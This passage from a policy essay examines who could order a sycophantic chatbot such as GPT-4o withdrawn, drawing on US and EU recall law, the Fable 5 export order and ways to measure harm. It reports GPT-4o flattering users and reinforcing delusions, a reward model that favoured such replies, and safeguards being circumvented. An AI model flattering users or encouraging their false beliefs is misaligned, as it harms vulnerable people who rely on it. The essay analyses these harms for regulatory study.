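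Neither study followed individuals from OxyContin to heroin. States with high OxyContin misuse may have differed in other ways that made heroin spread faster, and some states were closing reckless pain clinics around the same time. But a rival explanation would have to fit both the timing and the geography, which is difficult. The studies are also less informative about people who had not yet started misusing opioids. A teenager in 2015 could no longer start by crushing an OxyContin pill, but the benefit to her might take years to appear in death rates. Fentanyl, a far stronger opioid that had entered the heroin supply by then, worked against any such benefit.

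### Flavoured e-cigarettes

Several American states have restricted the sale of flavoured e-cigarettes, mainly to keep teenagers from starting. Adults who smoke can also use e-cigarettes as a less harmful replacement, so a restriction may lead some people to return to smoking or take it up. Abigail Friedman, Michael Pesko and Travis Whitacre tested this in *Flavored E-Cigarette Sales Restrictions and Young Adult Tobacco Use* (2024), using survey answers from about 240,000 people aged 18 to 29. In states that introduced restrictions, daily vaping fell by 3.6 percentage points and daily smoking rose by 2.2 points, relative to states that didn't.

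By one estimate, restrictions on vape flavours led to about six additional daily smokers for every ten fewer daily vapers. Because smoking is much more dangerous, the restrictions may have harmed the age group studied overall. The estimate assumes that smoking would otherwise have followed the same trend in both groups of states, and it doesn't cover the teenagers whom the laws were meant to protect. Even so, regulators removed a trait that many users liked, the flavour, while a more harmful product was on sale in the same shops.

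### Where GPT-4o's users could go

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ordinary chats for everyone in February 2026, without a buyback or an inspection. The remaining risk was that users would look elsewhere for the trait they valued.

The nearest substitute was the fixed version of GPT-4o from November 2024, which developers could still use. Anyone with a little technical skill could pay for access and talk to it through another program, and a small company could build an app around it. OpenAI had also let some of the customised chatbots that customers build on ChatGPT keep GPT-4o for longer. For devoted users the November version was imperfect, because it predated the updates of early 2025. In March 2025 OpenAI said it planned to bring those improvements to a fixed version, but Wu found that it had still not released one. Whether or not the older version is milder, ChatGPT's system for sending distressed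 users to another model doesn't operate in other developers' apps, so those developers have to supply any such protection.

Users can also stay with ChatGPT and instruct a newer model to talk like GPT-4o. This works at least partly, since Naveed and Fain made a recent OpenAI model more sycophantic with instructions alone. It is probably the least dangerous substitute, because a company can limit how much such instructions change the model's behavior, and its other safeguards still apply. Rival companion apps are harder to assess. Some may respond to a user in crisis better than GPT-4o did, but a company that earns money from users' attachment has little reason to discourage it.

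There is very little evidence on which of these routes people took. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that some people were building their own versions, but gave no numbers. Most of the 58 Soulmate users whom Banks questioned in 2023 had recreated their companion on another platform, but their app had closed altogether. The small share of #keep4o posts about alternatives doesn't show which routes people took either, and OpenAI hasn't published figures on cancellations or on how the remaining subscribers used its newer models.

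### Imitations and open-weight models

OpenAI never released GPT-4o's weights, so nobody outside the company can run an exact copy. A determined user can instead train an open-weight model on saved conversations with GPT-4o. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach by training small open models on answers from an earlier version of ChatGPT. Crowd-workers at first rated the imitations about as highly as the original, but more careful tests showed that the imitations had picked up ChatGPT's confident style and very little of its factual accuracy.

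That result is poor for most purposes, which is why the researchers called the promise false, but it is rather encouraging for someone who misses GPT-4o's manner. Imitation copies style best, and the open models available as a starting point are now much more capable. But the experiment didn't measure sycophancy or attachment, and the crowd-workers had no history with the original. Someone who had talked to GPT-4o every evening for a year would notice differences that the crowd-workers missed. No one seems to have published a blind test in which former users chat with an imitation and with the November 2024 version and say which is which, though it would be easy to run.

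An imitation could well be riskier than the model it replaces. It may flatter users just as much and be less knowledgeable, and there is no company to notice that a user is in danger or to correct the model later. If the imitation runs on a user's own computer, nobody else sees the conversations.

The same difficulty arises if the flattering model was open-weight from the start. Its maker can ask the websites that distribute the files to take them down, and ask companies that sell access to the model to stop. This might reach most casual users, who rarely run a model themselves, but it won't reach private copies or the altered versions that others have published under new names. A regulator couldn't even calculate a completion rate. NHTSA knows how many cars a manufacturer built, and the 6 per cent figure for household goods is also a share of a known total. A count of model downloads includes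 people who never opened the file and omits everyone who got a copy from a friend. The maker's best hope is to publish a corrected version that people prefer for other reasons.

### When substitution outweighs the benefit

An invented example shows how many users would have to move before a withdrawal did more harm than good. Suppose that a flattering model has 100,000 users and causes 20 serious injuries among them each year. The company's safer successor would cause 5. If a share s of the users moves to a riskier substitute and everyone else accepts the successor, the number of injuries per year is

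H = (1 − s) × 5 + s × R

where R is the number the substitute would cause if all 100,000 used it. The table gives H for two values of R, to compare with the 20 injuries if the company keeps the model.

| Share who move | Substitute causes 30 | Substitute causes 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| 10 per cent | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| 20 per cent | 10 | 16 |
| 40 per cent | 15 | 27 |

Withdrawal does net harm once s, the share of users who move to a substitute, exceeds (20 − 5) / (R − 5). This threshold is 60 per cent for the milder substitute and about 27 per cent for the more dangerous one. If the substitute is no worse than the original, withdrawal can't increase injuries however many people move. On these figures a company could withdraw the model with some confidence, because it seems unlikely that a quarter of all users would make the effort to find a dangerous replacement.

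The calculation assumes that the people who move are typical, but they are more likely to be the most attached users, and possibly the most vulnerable. Suppose the most devoted 10 per cent suffer half of the original 20 injuries, and only they move to the more dangerous substitute. The substitute triples each user's risk (60 injuries instead of 20 if everyone moved), so their 10 injuries become 30. The successor cuts the other users' 10 injuries to 2.5. The total rises from 20 to 32.5, whereas the table gives 10.5 for the same share of movers. People who misused OxyContin were a small minority of those who took opioids, and they were also the most likely to look for a replacement.

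The example so far also leaves out people who haven't started using the model. If another 100,000 would have joined the following year, the old model would injure 20 of them and the successor 5, since newcomers don't miss a model they never used. Across both groups that year, withdrawing the model leads to 37.5 injuries and keeping it leads to 40, but the devoted users suffer 20 more injuries than if the company had kept it.

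## Who can order a model withdrawn, and who should

Whether withdrawing a flattering model does more good than harm depends on facts that its maker is best placed to know, such as how many users would move to something worse. In the United States, the maker is also the only party that clearly has the power to withdraw a model for being sycophantic. Several agencies can order recalls, but Congress gave each one power over particular kinds of product, and a general chatbot fits none of them well.

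### American recall powers

NHTSA can order recalls only of motor vehicles and their equipment. If a chatbot built into a car's dashboard distracted drivers, the agency could act, but it has no authority over the same model on a phone at home.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission covers most household goods. After a hearing, it can order a company to stop selling a hazardous product and to offer buyers a repair, replacement or refund. The statute defines a consumer product as an "article", which suggests a physical object. In November 2025 the toymaker FoloToy suspended sales of a teddy bear that ran on GPT-4o, after a consumer group found that it would discuss sexual topics. The commission could have sought a recall of the bear, but probably not of GPT-4o used through a browser. The commission is also slow when a company resists. It began a case against Amazon over hazardous goods in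 July 2021 and issued its final order in January 2025.

The FDA can order recalls of medical devices, food and tobacco. It can only request a recall of most medicines, and if the maker refuses, it has to withdraw approval or go to court. A chatbot is a medical device only if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. An app advertised as a treatment for depression therefore comes under the FDA, while one advertised as a friendly companion generally doesn't, even if depressed people use both in the same way.

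The Federal Trade Commission has the widest reach because it can act against unfair or deceptive practices in almost any business. It has no recall procedure, but it can obtain orders with a similar effect. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years because the system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. That is probably the closest American precedent for withdrawing an AI system because of how it behaves, though the customers did not want to keep it.

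The FTC's statute treats a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. This test suits a valued defect fairly well, because users can't easily avoid flattery that looks like honest advice, and the commission would have to count their enjoyment as a benefit. If a company advertised a sycophantic model as trustworthy, the commission could also call that claim deceptive.

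So far the FTC has only gathered information. In September 2025 it voted 3–0 to order seven makers of companion chatbots to explain, among other things, how they limit harm to children. Such orders are for market studies, which can take years, but the agency can use the findings in investigations (Claims Journal, 2025). A separate consumer-protection inquiry began in the summer of 2026 and became public a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The agency then subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding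 AI safety probe*). This inquiry may have little to do with sycophancy, but the agency is collecting the kind of evidence it would need for a sycophancy case.

### The attorneys general

State attorneys general have come closest to demanding a recall for sycophancy. On December 9, 2025, 42 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Replika's developer, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to adopt recall procedures with a record of success, and to use them "if you cannot stem dangerous sycophantic or delusional outputs". They cited the Consumer Product Safety Commission's recall checklist, which is meant for physical goods, as an example. They also asked the companies to keep safety decisions separate from revenue decisions, let outsiders audit models, and notify users who had received harmful replies.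 They wanted the companies to commit to all of this by January 16, 2026.

The letter has no legal force, and the attorneys general of Texas and California, where most of the companies are based, did not sign it, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* pointed out. It defines a delusional output as anything false or likely to mislead the user, including replies that sound human. Almost every chatbot produces some outputs like that, so a recall on that ground could cover the whole industry. But the letter warns that companies may be breaking existing state laws on defective products and unfair practices. William Tong of Connecticut wanted the states to fill an "inexcusable federal vacuum", according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025).

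Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes ten counts, including strict liability for defective design, and an allegation that OpenAI designed sycophancy into GPT-4o. The complaint cites Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT convinced that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the chat logs and found that the model agreed with Brooks in 86 per cent of exchanges and flattered him in 91 per cent. Florida seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and an order to stop the alleged practices. Later that month, a group of states was investigating possible harm to OpenAI's users, according to *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026).

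On October 14 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits that use the same outside lawyers and contain long identical passages. Their main charge, as Bernard and Hendrix explain, is that OpenAI falsely claimed its products were safe. The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists six of the nine states now suing as signatories of the December letter. GPT-4o was no longer in ChatGPT when the first of them sued, so the suits can't lead to its recall. A court could still order OpenAI to change how its current models behave.

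### European powers

The EU AI Act explicitly lets authorities order a recall, but ties this power to breaches of the Act. Consumer law adds a more general power.

| Provision | Who acts | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 20 | The provider | High-risk systems that don't comply with the Act | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 79 | A national authority | Systems that present a risk and don't comply | August 2, 2026 |
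| AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | General-purpose models | August 2, 2026 |
| General Product Safety Regulation | The maker or a national authority | Dangerous consumer products | December 13, 2024 |

Article 20 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system that breaks the rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. The wording hasn't changed since adoption, according to Holistic AI's *Article 20*, but an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, as the National Law Review reported that month. The rules take effect later for AI built into products such as machinery than for other high-risk systems. The high-risk category mostly covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so it normally excludes a chatbot that people use for company or advice.

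The European Commission's *Article 79* sets out a procedure that isn't limited to high-risk systems. An authority that has reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights evaluates it, with particular attention to vulnerable groups. If the system breaks the AI Act's rules, the authority must require the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the provider doesn't, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country. That measure stands unless another country or the Commission objects within three months. The Commission's AI Office can exercise these powers over ChatGPT because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model behind it.

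Risk alone isn't enough to order a withdrawal under Article 79, however, and no rule in the Act specifically forbids sycophancy. The closest is the ban on manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. OpenAI would answer that it never set out to manipulate anyone. Article 82 lets authorities act against a dangerous system that complies with the Act, but only if the system is classed as high-risk.

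Article 93 of the *EU AI Act* lets the Commission "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The provider can first offer to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make that offer binding. Sycophancy would probably have to count as a "systemic risk at Union level" to justify such a request. Its measured effects on each user are small, but ChatGPT has an enormous number of users, so there are reasonable arguments both for and against counting it as one.

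The General Product Safety Regulation might allow a chatbot to be recalled without a breach of AI rules, if chatbots count as products. It defines a product as "any item" meant for consumers or likely to reach them, and its preamble mentions risks to mental health from connected products. In a recall, the company normally has to offer at least two of repair, replacement and refund, though these probably wouldn't help a user who misses GPT-4o.

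In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's developer to stop processing users' data immediately. It argued that the developer had no lawful basis for processing children's data, because a child can't make a valid contract for the service. This argument let it act without first proving that the chatbot had harmed anyone. The authority used the same kind of order against ChatGPT the following month, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. In 2025, the authority fined Replika's developer €5 million.

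Regulators can act quickly under privacy law because almost every chatbot handles personal data, but it is a clumsy way to correct a model's behaviour. The Replika order concerned Italians' data and the protection of children, but the users who grieved were adults around the world.

### The export-control order of June 2026

The American government has already forced two models off the market, though for computer security reasons. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. In response, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on June 12 to block foreign users, which Anthropic could do only by shutting both models down for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the technique. The filter also blocks more harmless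 requests than before.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor, and later reported that several less capable models could do the same things. No published standard existed for deciding who was right. Rozenshtein called the order a "standardless export letter" and urged Congress to write a proper framework.

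The legal basis was weak too. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it needs a licence from now on. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but covered foreigners of every nationality. It is also doubtful that answering a foreigner's question exports anything, because the user sees the reply but not the model's weights. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

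Just Security found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. In an executive order ten days earlier, the government had promised not to require licences for new models. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the directive imposed such a requirement, with less process than the voluntary scheme in the order. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of its next model at the government's request. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the government finished its voluntary framework in August but had not published it by October, leaving it unclear even which models the framework covers.

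A government can therefore remove a hosted model within hours, and the company will probably comply before it contests the order. But export controls wouldn't help against sycophancy, because they are meant to keep technology from foreigners. Americans lost Fable only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users. A company that could verify nationality would have kept serving Americans, including any the model was harming.

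### Leaving the decision to the company

Whoever decides whether to withdraw a flattering model needs good evidence, the ability to act quickly enough, and some protection from the company, politicians and devoted users. No existing institution has all three. The table gives a rough judgement of five candidates.

| Who decides | Access to evidence | Speed | Independence from the company | Independence from politicians | Resistance to users | Accountability |
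|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Best | Hours or days | None | Fairly good | Weak | Weak |
| Product-safety agency | Good on injuries, poor on models | Months or years | Good | Weak | Moderate | Good |
| Dedicated AI regulator | Good | Days or months | At risk | Weak | Moderate | Good |
| Courts and attorneys general | Good but slow | Usually years | Good | Strong for judges only | Strong | Good for judges, mixed for attorneys general |
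| Independent expert board | Depends on its legal powers | Weeks or months | Depends on who pays | Fairly good | Fairly strong | Weak |

The company has the conversations, knows how it trained the model and can test a replacement before releasing it. It began rolling back the April 2025 update within days, and a regulator is unlikely to act that fast. A company can also act on a suspicion, whereas a government needs grounds that will hold up in court. If the company withdraws a model too hastily, users can switch to a competitor.

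The objection to leaving the decision to the company is that it would be judging its own case. OpenAI let user approval outweigh its testers' doubts when it launched the April update, and in August it gave in to protesters within a day. A company can also retire a harmless model to save money and claim that safety required it. The attorneys general proposed that companies make named executives responsible for sycophancy and judge staff and leaders partly on safety, which might help. A committee of OpenAI's board can delay a launch until its safety concerns are addressed, but that is easier than withdrawing a model people are already attached to. The company should always be free to withdraw a model first, but someone else has to be able to order the withdrawal when it doesn't.

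### A safety agency or an AI regulator

An existing product-safety agency has recall procedures that courts have tested, staff who can recognise a pattern in complaints, and decades of experience with companies that play down injuries. Congress could extend the Consumer Product Safety Commission's powers to chatbots with a fairly short amendment. But the commission's staff are used to products that choke, burn or crush people, and would have to learn to test for a tendency that appears only across thousands of conversations.

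A new AI regulator could hire people who already know the field. It could run the same sycophancy tests on every major model and notice when one company's results got worse. But it would also deal with the same few companies every week, depend on them for information and recruit from them, so it might come to share their view of what is reasonable. The Consumer Product Safety Commission regulates thousands of firms, so it is less exposed to influence from any one of them.

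Neither is well protected from White House pressure. In 2025 President Trump removed the commission's three Democratic members, and the Supreme Court let the removals take effect while the case continued. A president who can dismiss regulators can press them to pursue a company he dislikes or spare one he favours. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* raises the possibility that an administration could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. It proposes a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants the government to be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism.

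The history of NHTSA suggests what an agency might do with a recall power. Congress created its predecessor in 1966 mainly to write safety standards for new cars. Mashaw and Harfst argue that courts helped push it towards recalls. A standard rests on predictions about designs that may not exist yet, and judges demanded strong evidence for those predictions. In 1972 a federal appeals court sent back the rule on automatic crash protection because the agency hadn't specified the test dummy precisely enough, and in 1978 another set aside central parts of a standard for truck brakes. A recall concerns a part that has already failed. Judges found such cases familiar and usually sided with the agency. Recalls were also popular, while the interlock had shown what could happen to a rule that drivers hated.

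An AI agency would face the same courts, so it too might neglect general standards and pursue cases against particular models instead. That would be a mistake, given that Mashaw and Harfst think recalls have done little for road safety. But a recall would bring no political reward if users valued the defect. GPT-4o's devoted users would have resented a recall much as drivers resented the interlock, and the agency might well have decided to do nothing. A regulator therefore needs a duty to publish its reasons when it closes a serious case without acting, because otherwise doing nothing will be its safest choice.

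### Courts, attorneys general and expert boards

A court can force a company to hand over internal documents and make its executives answer questions under oath. Federal judges have life tenure, so a petition with 20,000 signatures doesn't threaten their jobs. Injured people also testify at trials, but they were absent from the hearing that brought back Lotronex. The company wins if the evidence against it doesn't hold up under cross-examination.

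The main difficulty with lawsuits is that they are slow. The Raines sued in August 2025, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o six months later, before the case was close to trial. A judge can issue a preliminary injunction within weeks, but only if the plaintiff looks likely to win, and evidence about a model's general tendencies takes time to gather. The nine state suits could also produce nine different orders about the same model.

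Attorneys general have the subpoena powers of a regulator and don't have to wait for an injured person to come forward. Most are elected, and many go on to run for governor, which gives them good reason to take on an unpopular company and less reason to accept a dull but effective settlement. Outside lawyers who earn a share of the money recovered may also prefer penalties to better-behaved models. But there are more than 50 attorneys general, from both parties, so no president can direct or stop them all, which is a considerable advantage in the United States.

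An expert board would be the hardest body for users or politicians to pressure. Its members could include psychiatrists, statisticians and language model researchers, serving fixed terms. The National Transportation Safety Board works roughly this way. It investigates accidents and publishes its findings but can't order anyone to act on them, and its reports are influential partly because it has no rules of its own to defend. A similar AI board could report that a model encourages delusions without having to decide whether 100,000 people should lose access to it.

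Giving such a board the final decision is harder to justify. Voters can't remove its members, and expertise in psychiatry doesn't settle how to weigh one person's comfort against another's risk. Moving testimony can also sway experts, as it did the FDA's advisers when they heard the Lotronex patients. If companies paid for the board, it would probably have limited powers. Meta funds an Oversight Board that can overrule its decisions about individual posts but can only make recommendations on general policy.

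### The free-speech objection

Recalling a chatbot affects what may be said, unlike recalling brakes. Officials who can withdraw a model for agreeing too readily might use that power against models that agree with people whose views they oppose. One administration could call it sycophancy when a chatbot supports a user who distrusts vaccines, and the next could say the same when a chatbot supports a teenager who wants to change gender. President Trump has already issued an order against "woke AI", and the Center for American Progress fears that his government could secretly demand changes to what models say as a condition of release.

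The First Amendment might protect chatbots in two ways. A company chooses how its model should answer, much as an editor chooses what to print, so the replies could count as the company's speech. Users also have rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign communist mail until the addressee asked for it, because the law burdened the right to receive ideas. A GPT-4o user could argue that she has the same right to receive the model's flattery. Courts have also hesitated to treat words as defective products. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who needed liver transplants after they relied on a mushroom encyclopedia and ate poisonous mushrooms.

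The comparison with an editor is weakest for sycophancy. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that social media companies exercise protected judgement in arranging their feeds, but it expressly left aside feeds that respond only to what users seem to want. A model that has learned to agree because agreement earns approval looks similar to those feeds. OpenAI also called the flattery in its April update an unintended mistake, so it can't easily defend that flattery as its own message. But users' right to receive speech doesn't depend on what the company meant, so they may have a better case than OpenAI.

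No court has settled these questions. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether a model's weights are speech, but argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections anyway. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, when it required the censor to decide quickly, go promptly to court and carry the burden of proof. The Fable letter was confidential, took effect immediately and left it to others to sue. The government may have even less room to restrict open-weight models, since publishing files looks more like publishing a book than running a service does. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent rulings leave little scope for regulating such models.

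Informal pressure may be more dangerous to free speech than a recall order. A company that withdraws a model after a private phone call from an official can't easily challenge the call, and its users may never learn about it. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech they dislike, but a court can't stop coercion unless someone knows about it. In this respect, a formal recall power with published reasons is safer than no formal power, if officials would get models withdrawn informally anyway.

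The power can also be narrow. An investigator can detect sycophancy by keeping the facts fixed and varying only the user's hopes, without deciding which verdict is correct. A regulator limited to this test could order a company to make its model consistent but couldn't tell it which side to take on vaccines. However, a consistent model could still encourage every user's delusions, and to call a belief a delusion, somebody has to decide that it is false. That judgement is easy when a man thinks his mother is a spy and much harder when he thinks his government is lying. A recall should therefore also require evidence of serious injury, which would usually prevent recalls over unpopular opinions.

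### Dividing the decision

The five candidates have different weaknesses, so dividing the work among them would be better than choosing one. An expert board with legal access to companies' records could investigate and publish a finding on whether a model has a dangerous tendency. A regulator could decide what to do about it, and a court could review the order quickly. The company could correct or withdraw the model at any stage. In an emergency, the regulator could suspend a model at once, but the suspension would lapse after, say, 30 days unless a judge extended it.

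Separating the finding from the order would also give users a proper role. The board could set aside their petitions, which have no bearing on whether a model encourages delusions. But the regulator should have to hear from users before choosing between a correction, a gradual withdrawal and an immediate one, because what they would lose is highly relevant to that choice. Users would then have less reason to complain that no one had asked them, which was a large part of the protest over GPT-4o.

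This arrangement would be slower than a letter from the Commerce Department, and a company could use every handover to delay. Congress would have to create the system and could still overrule it, as it did with the interlock. The Center for American Progress describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these problems.

Until Congress acts, the state suits are the most likely source of an American recall power over sycophantic models. To settle them, OpenAI could agree to outside testing and to a recall procedure like the one the attorneys general requested in December 2025. A judge could then enforce the agreement as a court order. It would bind only OpenAI, but a free-speech challenge would be much harder to bring because the company had consented.

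## What evidence should trigger a recall

Complaints and low ratings, the usual warnings of a defect, fail with a flattering model because satisfied users rarely complain and give higher ratings the more it flatters them. The reward models that companies use in training can have the same weakness. *Who's in Charge?* tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that it still sometimes gave higher scores to replies that were more likely to displace the user's own judgement.

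Random checks wouldn't find much either. The same study covered 1.5 million conversations with Claude, and fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. An inspector who read a thousand conversations might well find none, although the same rate at ChatGPT's scale would mean a great many. A regulator therefore needs other signals, and a rule for how strong they must be before it acts.

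### Thresholds in existing law

The leading definition of a defect in car law comes from the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), usually called the Wheels case. In the early 1960s GM sold about 200,000 pickup trucks with a very popular optional wheel, and some of the wheels broke. In 1968 the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader reported one accident in a letter to the government, which prompted an investigation. GM blamed owners who had overloaded their trucks, often with campers.

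The court held that a part is defective if it has "a significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee, such as some overloading, but a part that simply wears out with age isn't defective. The government doesn't have to explain why a part meant to last the life of the vehicle failed, though the maker can defend itself by proving abuse that nobody could have foreseen. The court also read "unreasonable" in "unreasonable risk" as calling for a "commonsense" balancing of safety against cost.

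The government had statements from 160 owners reporting 436 failures, about 0.05 per cent of the 810,000 wheels. The court considered that number significant, but sent the case back because some of the trucks had been badly overloaded. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia later explained in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987) that the number of failures has to be more than trivial but needn't be a substantial percentage of the total.

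This test suits chatbots because it can cover rare harm and doesn't excuse a company when a lonely user relied on the model more than the instructions advised. But a user's delusion may have nothing to do with the model, so it isn't plainly a failure in the way a broken wheel is. The government faced a similar difficulty in the 1987 case. It claimed that the rear brakes of GM's X-cars locked too early and made the cars skid, but any car can skid. The government lost, and on appeal, the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988) contrasted the government's "circumstantial evidence of performance failure" with the broken wheels of the earlier case.

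Other regimes set different thresholds and deadlines:

| Regime | Threshold | When the company must report |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety | Within 5 working days of finding the defect |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | Information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product is hazardous | Within 24 hours |
| FDA, for an order to recall a medical device | A reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Within 10 working days of starting a correction or removal to reduce a health risk |
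| EU General Product Safety Regulation | A dangerous product, with faster action for a serious risk | Immediately |

The commission's 24-hour duty requires a company to report before it is sure, though it may first investigate for up to 10 working days. A separate rule doesn't depend on the company's judgement. If three lawsuits over deaths or grievous injuries from the same product end in settlements or judgments for the plaintiffs within a two-year period, the manufacturer must report them. Applied to chatbots, that rule would require a report even if every surviving user was content with the product.

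The FDA sorts recalls into three classes. In Class I, the product has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. In Class II, it may cause temporary or reversible harm, or the chance of serious harm is remote. In Class III, it is unlikely to cause any harm. The classes indicate how urgent a recall is after someone has decided on it, not whether to start one. A model that congratulates heart patients on stopping their tablets would probably belong in Class I if the FDA regulated it.

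In the EU, a serious risk is one that requires rapid intervention by the authorities, even if its effects aren't immediate. The law firm Cooley explains that authorities can now presume a serious risk in more situations without assessing it themselves. They can do so when well-documented evidence links a product feature to a serious risk, though the manufacturer can contest this. They can also do so when the company has already recalled or withdrawn the product, unless it did so for "mere commercial reasons". A company that retires a flattering model and gives low usage as the only reason would avoid that second presumption.

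### Recalls of AI medical devices

Regulators already have some experience of recalling medical AI. Chen, Teng and colleagues, in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, counted 162 recalls among 878 devices that the FDA had authorised by March 2024. The most common cause was software design, with 68 recalls (42 per cent). For another 37, the manufacturer was still investigating the cause. Changes to software, processes, labels or suppliers caused 11 recalls (7 per cent), compared with 5 per cent for all medical devices. Five per cent of 162 is about eight, so the difference could easily be chance.

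Software design is the nearest category to a behavioural defect. But the harms Chen and colleagues describe are wrong doses, faulty diagnoses and devices that stop working, all of which a doctor would want fixed. These recalls show that a regulator can handle faulty AI when its users want it fixed, but they offer little guidance on detecting a fault that users like.

### Counting serious incidents

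Deaths, violence and psychiatric emergencies are the strongest reasons to recall a model, so a count of them is an obvious trigger and would be familiar to any safety agency. But the count would leave out injuries that nobody traces to the model and small harms to many people, such as prolonged quarrels.

Companies can see more incidents than anyone else, but even they miss many. A small OpenAI team that reads disturbing chats can't keep up with them, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. Automatic alarms can fail too, as Chakarian (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*. A company could keep its incident count low by searching less carefully, deleting logs sooner, settling claims confidentially or classifying a death as misuse. A company that searched carefully would report more incidents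 and look more dangerous, so a regulator should also require companies to report how many conversations they review and how they choose them.

Two American state laws require AI companies to report incidents, but neither covers this kind of harm. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition covers death or injury caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk, and harm from a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as an attack with a biological weapon, so a thousand separate suicides wouldn't qualify. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets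 a 72-hour deadline but is also aimed at catastrophes.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, comes closer. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. But referrals rise both when a safeguard improves and when more users are in danger, so the number would be a poor trigger for a recall.

### The base-rate problem

Even a complete count of users in crisis wouldn't show that a model had caused the crises. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of one in a given week. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, sets the estimate for psychosis and mania beside the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had recently claimed. Multiplying the two gives the right-hand column:

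| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. The numbers are large, but many of these people would have been in crisis even without ChatGPT. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* mentions that 23.4 per cent of American adults had a mental illness in the past year. That figure is too broad for a comparison because it includes mild illnesses and covers a whole year.

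A closer comparison is possible for suicidal planning. In the US government's 2023 household survey on drug use and health, about 1.4 per cent of adults had made a suicide plan in the past year. Suppose that ChatGPT's users are similar, that those who make a plan are in danger for an average of w weeks a year, and that they all tell ChatGPT. The share who show signs in a given week would then be

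1.4% × w / 52

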